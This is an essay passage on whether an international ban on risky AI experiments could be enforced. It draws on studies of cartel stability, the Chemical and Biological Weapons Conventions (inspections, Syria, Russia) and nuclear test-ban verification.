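Many cartels last for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared nine samples of cartels, some dating back to the nineteenth century. The average lifespan ranged from 3.7 years, in a sample of international cartels between the world wars, to 10 years, for Japanese export cartels that were legal and had the state's active support. Many cartels fell apart in less than a year, though, while many others lasted five to ten years and a few lasted for decades. The diamond cartel run by De Beers lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

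Cheating seldom ended the cartels that historians have studied closely. Levenstein and Suslow examined 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries and found that only three ended because of cheating. New competitors ended over a third. About a quarter ended because the members could not agree on how to share the gains or adjust the terms, and such bargaining trouble affected almost every cartel in the group. Larger statistical samples are less favorable to Stigler's critics, attributing 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement". But that category combines secret violations with open quarrels, so it doesn't show how many breakdowns cheating caused.

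Both common causes of cartel collapse, new competitors and quarrels over terms, have counterparts in an AI ban. A state that never joined would be like a new competitor, and members would quarrel again each time better algorithms forced them to lower the legal limit. On this evidence, a coalition might do well to worry less about secret cheating and more about these two problems.

The threat of retaliation does seem to be real, since at least one firm broke a cartel agreement when the threat disappeared. Before the First World War, Dow Chemical and a group of German producers had divided the world market for bromine, with some regions reserved for the Germans. When the war cut off German exports, Dow saw that the Germans could no longer punish it and started selling in their regions.

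Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of them. Only six ended mainly because of cheating, and those six lasted 7.7 years on average. Many others continued even though some members cheated occasionally or all the time.

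The members worked to monitor one another. Four out of five cartels exchanged data on sales, output and prices. Makers of insulated pipe had their auditors certify each year's sales and exchanged the certificates. A Zurich company called Fides collected regular reports from members of several European cartels and sent back combined figures. It acted as a sort of shared inspectorate, with no power to punish. Four out of five cartels also divided up territories or customers. When only one member is supposed to sell in a country, any other member's product found there is evidence of cheating.

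A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to correct deviations. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from members that had sold too little. Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. The 19 percent of cartels that actually retaliated were more likely to collapse. Punishment may still be useful, because the threat of it was present in nearly every cartel and a group already falling apart has more violations to punish. But the pattern suggests that a coalition is in trouble if it often has to carry out its threats.

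The number of members made no measurable difference in this study or earlier ones, although most of these cartels were small, averaging 7.4 members. Impatience did matter. A cartel was much more likely to break up if one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, as the formula predicts for a member with a low *d*. A government that expects to fall within months, or to lose a war, might behave similarly. General interest rates had no clear effect on these 81 cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied over 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found more breakups when real interest rates were high.

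All these numbers come from an unrepresentative sample. Economists know about most of these cartels because prosecutors caught them, and about the rest because records happened to survive. A cartel that fails within weeks may leave no trace, which makes the average lifespan look longer than it is. Levenstein and Suslow think their estimate may err in this direction. The sample also excludes cartels that nobody ever discovered, some of which may have been the best run. And a cartel can exist on paper for years with little effect on prices. So the averages show that rivals sometimes sustain an agreement for a decade, but not what fraction of attempts succeed.

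Better samples would not remove a further difficulty in applying this evidence to an AI ban. Cartels tolerate a little cheating because the other members lose little from it. If one vitamin maker sells 3 percent too much, the others lose some money and argue about it at the next meeting. A cartel that lasted ten years with a violation every few months counts as a success in these studies, but an AI ban with the same record would be a catastrophic failure if each violation were an experiment that could end civilization. The evidence is encouraging for a ban with a wide safety margin, but much less so for one with none.

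### Grain and sugar

Two old American cartels left good enough records for economists to study how enforcement worked from week to week. In the 1880s a group of railroads called the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time, set rates and market shares for freight, mostly grain, going east from Chicago. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched back and forth between collusion and competition, as his work with Green would predict, and found that they had. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, press reports from the time indicate that the cartel was working in 203 of the 328 weeks, while Porter's statistical estimate is 246. By either count, it broke down and recovered several times.

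If secret cheating caused the breakdowns, they should have followed weeks in which one railroad carried an unusually large share of the freight. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for such signs and found little evidence that they mattered. Unexpected changes in demand did matter, which gives some support to Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh found something similar using grain prices, and traced the unstable periods to surprises in the New York market. Many of the price wars seem to have started when no railroad had cheated.

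*The JEC Revisited* calls the railroad cartel "at best partially successful" and blames the railroads' heavy debts, noting that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same years. Some historians go further and argue that the railroads' private agreements never stopped cheating, and that the companies needed the state power of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator created in 1887, to do so. If they are right, the railroads' experience counts in favour of central control.

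The sugar refiners had more success with a different approach. In December 1927, fourteen companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States founded the Sugar Institute. An executive at one of the companies took more than 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings, which *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) used to reconstruct how the Institute worked. The Institute made rules about how members could sell, so that secret discounts would be hard to hide, but it never fixed prices or quotas. Members could not give quantity discounts or sign long-term contracts. They had to report every sale of water-damaged sugar, because a refiner could secretly give a favoured customer a discount by billing good sugar as damaged.

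Refiners already gained nothing by cutting prices openly. By a long-standing trade custom, price cuts took effect at once but rises only after a day. Buyers therefore waited to see whether other refiners would match a cut, which they always did, often within minutes. Because rivals matched open cuts so quickly, the Institute could concentrate on secret ones.

The rules cost the members money. When large buyers in Buffalo asked to receive their sugar by barge and offered to pay the much higher railroad rate, the Institute refused because barge freight made it too easy to hide a rebate. A limit on the size of AI training runs has a similar drawback, since it would forbid many harmless projects to get a rule that outsiders can check.

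Genesove and Mullin estimate that the refiners' margin over cost, as a share of price, more than doubled, to about three-quarters of what a monopoly had once achieved. At weekly meetings, an accused company could present evidence to clear its name, so the Institute worked like a court that could not enforce its rulings. When members found cheating, they mostly ignored it or matched it, and reserved harsh punishment for massive violations. Green and Porter's model leaves out this kind of communication. Communication matters because a coalition that can ask questions before it retaliates will start fewer conflicts by mistake.

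Outsiders gradually reduced the Institute's gains. Imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, rose from less than half a percent of American consumption before the Institute to 6 percent in its first year and almost 15 percent by 1933. Congress cut imports in 1934, but a worldwide coalition could not count on such help. The Institute ended in 1936, when the Supreme Court outlawed most of its practices.

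The American electrical equipment industry of the 1950s comes closer to the problem of the decisive prize. Some forty manufacturers rigged bids on about twenty products. For switchgear, where orders were small and frequent, they used a formula that picked a new winner every two weeks. No formula would work for turbine generators, where a single order could be worth a year's sales, so the conspirators had to stay in regular contact and negotiate. They still colluded, but losing even a very large turbine order did not put a company out of business for good.

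### Informers and large members

Governments have learned to break up cartels by offering leniency to members that confess. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered automatic immunity from criminal punishment to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins, and the European Commission adopted its own leniency policy in 1996. American applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. In the game, leniency raises the payoff for betraying the group.

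Companies use the offer of leniency selectively. Facing prosecution over vitamins, the French company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, where a large outside producer had already ruined the scheme. It kept quiet about a second cartel that controlled its whole market and was still profitable. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* reports no significant effect from the stronger American amnesty policy, so the large number of applications may make leniency look more effective than it was.

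Leniency, which weakens cartels, could strengthen a ban on AI experiments. The conspirators would be the people running the secret experiment, and any engineer or supplier among them could be the first to report it. Employees have exposed several cartels this way, including one in lysine, another feed additive, in 1995. But Rhône-Poulenc's choice suggests that insiders are most willing to give up a project when it is failing, so leniency is least likely to expose a secret experiment that is going well, which is the kind that matters most.

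Some groups instead rely on their largest member to enforce limits. The usual example is Saudi Arabia in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of states that set oil production targets for themselves. Economists call Saudi Arabia a swing producer because it can cut output when demand is weak, so that members with higher costs or tighter budgets do not have to, and raise output to push the price down if the others cheat too much. One rich member thus pays for much of the enforcement, and the rest do not have to agree on who should punish whom.

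Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their survey because governments also care about economic stability and political influence, and because they have means of enforcement that companies lack. These differences make OPEC a weaker test than a private cartel, but they are also reasons to study it more closely when considering an AI ban. A country that controls the supply of advanced chips could play a part like Saudi Arabia's, rewarding members that comply and cutting off those that do not. But Levenstein and Suslow point out that a dominant member can be hard to discipline when the others are small. If the chip supplier cheats, the other members may be unable to punish it enough to make it comply.

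## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors and one without

States have also tried to hold one another to limits on weapons, where cheating can kill people, whereas cheating in a cartel usually loses the other members only money. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are natural to compare because they bind nearly the same countries to similar promises, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

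The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now more than 185 countries, may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they already have. They set up a shared inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check compliance. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries that are not members of the convention.

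Both treaties mostly ban substances according to their purpose, because the same substances often have legitimate uses. A company may need a poisonous chemical to make plastics, and a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine. An inspector who finds either one still has to work out what it is for.

The chemical convention has one very large success. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American, and destroyed all of it under OPCW inspection. Russia and the United States missed both the original deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last of the eight, in July 2023. The other members did not penalize either country for the delay.

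### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state that joins the chemical convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. All later inspections start from this declaration, so leaving something out is itself a violation.

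Inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare what they see with the state's declaration. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 of these routine inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then it had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The Society describes the visits as cooperative. They make it hard to divert chemicals from a declared plant, but they reveal very little about undeclared plants.

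The convention covers undeclared plants through challenge inspections, which any member can request and no host may refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours and by a vote of three-quarters of all its members. The Council has 41 seats (Government of Slovenia, *Slovenia elected to the Executive Council*, 2025), so a suspect would need 31 votes to block an inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members decline to block it, whereas a single objection can prevent one under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

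The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can then keep it outside the site for up to 108 hours. Five days can therefore pass between the warning and the first look inside, which is too little time to remove a large factory but might be enough to clean out a small laboratory. From 12 hours after the landing, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors are in, the two sides negotiate what the convention calls managed access. The host may cover equipment or lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it makes a real effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation.

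The inspectors report facts, and governments judge whether a state has broken the treaty. The treaty is not entirely clear about who makes that judgment. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council can. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, which is 28 votes, so any 14 members can block a decision by withholding their votes.

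If the Council thinks a state has broken the rules, it asks the state to fix the problem by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Conference of all members can suspend some of its rights. If the damage to the convention is serious, the Conference can also recommend that members take collective measures. Either body can refer the gravest cases to the UN Security Council, which alone can authorise force. No state has a veto until a case reaches the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action against itself or an ally.

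### The inspection nobody has requested

Scher cites the challenge inspection as a precedent for international search warrants in AI but notes that no state has ever used it. The OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in 2001, according to the news list on its website. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba once accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

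Governments plausibly have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to say where to look and why, which may give away a spy or reveal how good its satellites are. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect gets a clean record, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The suspect can also respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases. Governments usually have gentler options too, such as asking for an explanation, directly or through the Council, or sending experts with the host's consent. Trapp thinks this informal approach worked well until chemical weapons came back into use in Syria.

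A challenge inspection was an obvious option in April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions one of the targets. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and had reported no forbidden activity there. The governments that ordered the strikes could reply that they already knew enough, that they wanted to punish Syria, and that Syria would have used the five days to hide whatever it had. An inspection could have checked for forbidden activity at a site, but it would not have imposed a penalty to discourage another attack.

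An unused right to request inspections may still deter violations. Some government may have decided against building a secret factory because inspectors could turn up there, and outsiders would have no evidence of that decision. Successful cartels also seldom carried out their threats, but their members generally expected the others to retaliate against cheating. By contrast, nobody has requested an inspection in 29 years, so a government planning a violation has good reason to think that nobody will.

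### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, on 21 August 2013. The US government put the dead at 1,429, and other estimates run from about 250 to 1,750. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, and Russia, Syria's main ally, helped arrange an alternative. Syria joined the convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack, and so agreed to accept inspectors. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from Russia and the United States and the threat of air strikes.

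The first year went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had shipped all of them out of the country despite its civil war. Other countries destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

But Syria had not declared everything. Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014. States can legally own chlorine because it is an ordinary industrial chemical, but using it as a weapon is forbidden. In April 2017, an attack with sarin, which Syria was supposed to have given up, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the attacking aircraft had come from, but this did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later.

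By this time, UN members were disputing who could publicly assign blame for the attacks. The Security Council had created a joint investigation with the OPCW in 2015. The investigation blamed Syrian government forces for Khan Shaykhun and several chlorine attacks, and the Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. In the autumn of 2017, Russia vetoed three resolutions to extend the investigation's mandate, and it ended. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons.

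The other states got around the veto in June 2018, when the members of the OPCW voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the attackers in Syria. In April 2020 its new Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine, in an attack that hit a hospital (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). A coalition can thus sometimes move a task from a body where one state has a veto to a body where no state does.

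The penalty came slowly. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported, with Russia, China and Iran among those against. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026). Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, as Abdulghany points out.

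This was a very mild form of what Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. The Syrian government, which was fighting for its survival, lost some of its voting rights in The Hague four years after the attacks on al-Lataminah. To deter a government in that position, the organisation would need to withhold something the government badly wanted.

### What the inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Syria's President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. This made it possible to check what they had missed, which is rare for an inspection regime. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. By May 2026, the inspectors had information pointing to more than 100 others and had visited just over 20 of them. That month, they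 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria had since found another production facility and a previously unknown chemical used to make nerve agents (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, apparently unfilled. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first time since 2014 that the organisation had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in late November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

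The inspectors had been right to be suspicious. From 2014 onwards they kept a list of problems with Syria's declaration, which grew to 26 items, and they reported every month that the declaration was incomplete. They knew Syria was hiding something, but they could not find the weapons without the government's help, and knowing about the gaps did not give anyone the means to close them. The inspectors were stuck at this point for ten years, even though they had already detected the violation, which most discussions of verification treat as the difficult step.

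Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the authorities to leave them in place, but when a team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syria opened an investigation. It had also told the other members that it lacked the money and expertise to finish the work alone. Abdulghany puts the extra cost for 2027 at about 12.3 million euros.

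In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) counts 66 states that co-sponsored the Qatari draft. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, and 19 of the 26 problems were still open. The members had made reinstatement possible anyway in November 2025 with a decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), that recalled the old conditions but let the Council take progress into account. Reinstatement is hard to object to in Syria's case, since the people who used the weapons had fled or lost power. Still, a future violator may notice that the members set conditions for lifting a penalty and later lifted it before those conditions were met.

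Individuals may yet face punishment too. Syria is investigating a group of suspects that includes several of Assad's former major generals, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. The OPCW is also still naming attackers. In January 2026 it reported that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The finding may matter to the victims and to a court, but it took more than nine years, and a ban meant to stop an irreversible experiment could not wait nearly that long.

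A single controller with its own army and no veto to block it could have searched the suspicious sites in 2014. But it would have had to fight its way to them through a civil war, and after September 2015 it would have met Russian forces as well. Overruling Russia would be dangerous even if it had no veto in the Security Council.

### Russia

In Syria the coalition faced a small state with a powerful protector. With Russia it has faced the protector itself.

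In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer in connection with the attack. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, and Britain identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied any part in it. More than twenty countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation.

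German doctors treated the opposition politician Alexei Navalny for Novichok poisoning in 2020, and the OPCW again confirmed the type of chemical. In 2021, 45 countries formally asked Russia to explain, and Russia answered with questions of its own. Nobody requested a challenge inspection. The members did update the rules in 2019, when they agreed by consensus, with Russia taking part, to add Novichoks to the list of most tightly controlled chemicals.

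Russia had destroyed almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under inspection by 2017, but in all likelihood its agents were also using Novichok. Routine inspections were good at accounting for thousands of tonnes, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount. That limitation may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent chemical warfare. A ban under which one undetected violation could cause a catastrophe would need to detect much smaller violations.

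Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill falls under the chemical convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that members could also raise the case under the biological convention. His answer settled the legal question but left governments to decide what to do.

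The OPCW can't identify the attackers in Ukraine either, because the power to identify attackers that its members gave it in 2018 covers only Syria. Members would have to decide case by case whether to extend it to other countries. OPCW experts have made three visits at Ukraine's request, and in several instances they confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS in battlefield samples. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and Arias told the Council in March 2026 that the number of allegations was still growing. In July 2025 Russia asked for a visit too, and eight months later it was still discussing the legal and technical details with the OPCW. In his March speech, Arias also said that the OPCW could not act on its own initiative over reported chemical attacks in Sudan.

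Russia has faced consequences inside the organisation. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time in the OPCW's history, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reported. It won 65 votes and needed 66. In 2025 it won 51, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. On 24 November 2026 it again failed to win a seat, and Estonia and Poland took the Eastern European seats, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026).

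It is unclear whether the members were punishing Russia for chemical weapons. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the 2023 result to both the invasion of Ukraine and violations of the convention, but because the ballot was secret, no one can tell from the vote how much each reason mattered. After the 2026 vote, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the Council. A group that size could block any substantive decision by voting together. Excluding a suspected violator can therefore also make a coalition less balanced, which lets the violator argue that the coalition's judgments are political.

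### A ban without inspectors

The biological convention came first, and its negotiators left out inspections partly because they could not agree on them. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union refused to let foreigners inspect its territory. American officials also doubted that inspections could work, since a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines and can switch between the two quickly. The negotiators accepted a ban without verification because it seemed better than having no ban.

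Members of the treaty can consult one another, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Russia is the only state that has done so. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for the resolution that would have started an investigation. Since 1987 members have also promised to exchange yearly reports about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many do not send them. A small unit in Geneva provides administrative support.

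The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments chosen to keep its official text. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If that view was common, inspections of the abandoned American plants might have weakened one motive for the programme, but they would not have removed others, such as military ambition and the careers of the people involved.

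The first serious sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a nearby military facility but had no right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the meat story believable for years. The decisive evidence came in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system.

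The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites that Pasechnik had described. Their hosts had cleaned the equipment and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors left convinced that he was right. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, but these lapsed within a few years amid disputes about access. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to the other two.

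An inspectorate might well have caught the programme earlier with a short-notice visit to Sverdlovsk in 1979. Routine visits to declared vaccine plants probably would not have exposed it, because its staff had cover stories ready for them. The 1991 visits worked because a defector had revealed what to look for.

Iraq's experience gives some support to this view. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with sweeping powers, backed by economic sanctions and the threat of force. This was about as close as the world has come to a single controller enforcing a weapons ban in one country. The inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme in July 1995, and disclosed much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Strong central powers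 helped, but finding the programme still took more than four years and some luck. It also required that no permanent member of the Security Council protect Iraq, and that unity did not last.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet revelations, members of the biological convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the checks it lacked. The protocol would require declarations, provide for visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspicious sites, and create an organisation in The Hague or Geneva to run all of this. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

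In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put the secrets of biological defence programmes and drug companies at risk. American pharmaceutical companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks have never resumed. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda.

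The American argument had some force, because a cheater with a small laboratory could probably pass a visit it knew was coming, and the clean report would then give false comfort. European governments, most of which had supported the text, thought that even an imperfect system would make cheating harder and give members a legal right to ask questions. Syria gives the Europeans some support, because inspectors used its declaration to show that the declaration was false. Without the duty to declare, there would have been no list of 26 problems. But the United States could point out that the list changed nothing in practice for ten years.

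The protocol failed before it took effect because one powerful member decided that inspections would harm it more than its rivals, and no one could overrule it. An AI ban may be more likely to fail this way than through violations at a secret site, because leading companies keep valuable secrets in the same buildings that inspectors would want to enter.

### What difference the inspectors made

| | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
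|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks | Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes and destroyed it all under inspection | No inspectors to check what states destroyed |
| Undeclared stocks | OPCW noticed the gaps in Syria's account, but found the weapons only after Assad fell | A defector exposed the Soviet programme after about 15 years |
| Attribution | OPCW identifies chemicals on request, and attackers only in Syria | No standing body; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use |
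| Punishment | Members suspended Syria's rights and voted Russia off the Council | None under the treaty |

The inspectors made the clearest difference to declared stocks. The United States and Russia could each see that the other's weapons were being destroyed without having to trust its word. This result is the least relevant to a ban on AI experiments, which would have no stockpile to destroy, though it would have something similar if members had to hand over their chips. The chemical inspectors did better than nothing, but not very well, against undeclared activity, which matters more for AI. The two treaties differ less in how violators were punished than in their formal institutions. The harshest penalties, such as sanctions and missile strikes, came from individual states or small groups of states that could have acted without any convention.

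Inspectors don't explain the whole difference, since the two kinds of weapon differ in other ways. By the 1990s the big military powers had little use for chemical weapons, because well-equipped troops can protect themselves against them and both superpowers had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, so some of those 72,304 tonnes would have been destroyed anyway. A state that expects AI to bring it a decisive advantage would be giving up much more by accepting a ban.

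Biological weapons are also easier to hide. A programme can be small, uses equipment that every vaccine maker owns, and does not need to keep large stocks. This is partly why the treaty has no inspectors, and it would make any inspectors less effective. The treaty's record might have been nearly as bad even with an inspection protocol.

States also wrote the two conventions at different times, the biological one in the middle of the Cold War and the chemical one just after it ended, when Russia was willing to accept inspections that the Soviet Union had refused for decades. Better relations could have led states both to accept inspectors and to comply with the ban.

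Russia after the Cold War allows a slightly fairer comparison because both bans applied to the same country. Russia destroyed its declared chemical weapons under OPCW inspection but kept foreigners out of its military biological laboratories. That fits the idea that a binding agreement with inspectors can secure access that goodwill alone does not. However, the United States and other countries paid for part of the chemical destruction, which made it attractive to a government short of money, and nobody outside Russia knows how much there was to find in the biological laboratories.

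## Nuclear test bans: a prohibition on experiments watched from a distance

A nuclear test is an experiment in which engineers set off a device to learn whether a design works and use the measurements to improve the next one. A state that stops testing keeps the weapons it has but gives up new knowledge, which is roughly what an AI ban would require of its members. Governments have seldom had inspectors at one another's test sites, so they have had to monitor compliance with test bans mostly through instruments hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

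States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attributes 1,054 of them to the United States, 715 to the Soviet Union and 45 to China. Treaties in 1963, 1974 and 1996 gradually narrowed which tests were allowed.

### The open-air ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Public protest over fallout, the radioactive dust that tests spread across farmland and cities, had pushed governments towards it. The parties banned only the tests that each could detect alone. Underground tests stayed legal because the negotiators could not agree on how to check for them. Aircraft can collect fallout from an open-air test far outside the country that held it, but a small underground explosion looks much like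 an earthquake on a seismometer, an instrument that records ground motion. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle such cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

The treaty created no inspectorate or penalties, yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. The treaty also forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris across borders. Some did, and the governments only complained. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

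The 1963 ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Both superpowers moved testing underground and conducted well over half of their tests after signing. An AI ban that covered only the experiments easiest to see might have a similar result.

### The 150-kiloton limit and the charge of Soviet cheating

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT, an explosive.) The limit was a political compromise. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a negotiator's memoir, recalls that the delegation left the number to the two leaders and that the negotiator expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons. The treaty did not take effect until 1990,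 but both governments promised to respect the limit in the meantime.

Under the treaty, the two sides would exchange data about the rock at their test sites only once it was in force. Until then, each had to estimate the other's yields from the size of the seismic signal. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, but the magnitude at a given yield depends on geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the colder, harder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries them well. The same explosion therefore registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher at Semipalatinsk. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula there overestimated the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons looked like an illegal one of about 400.

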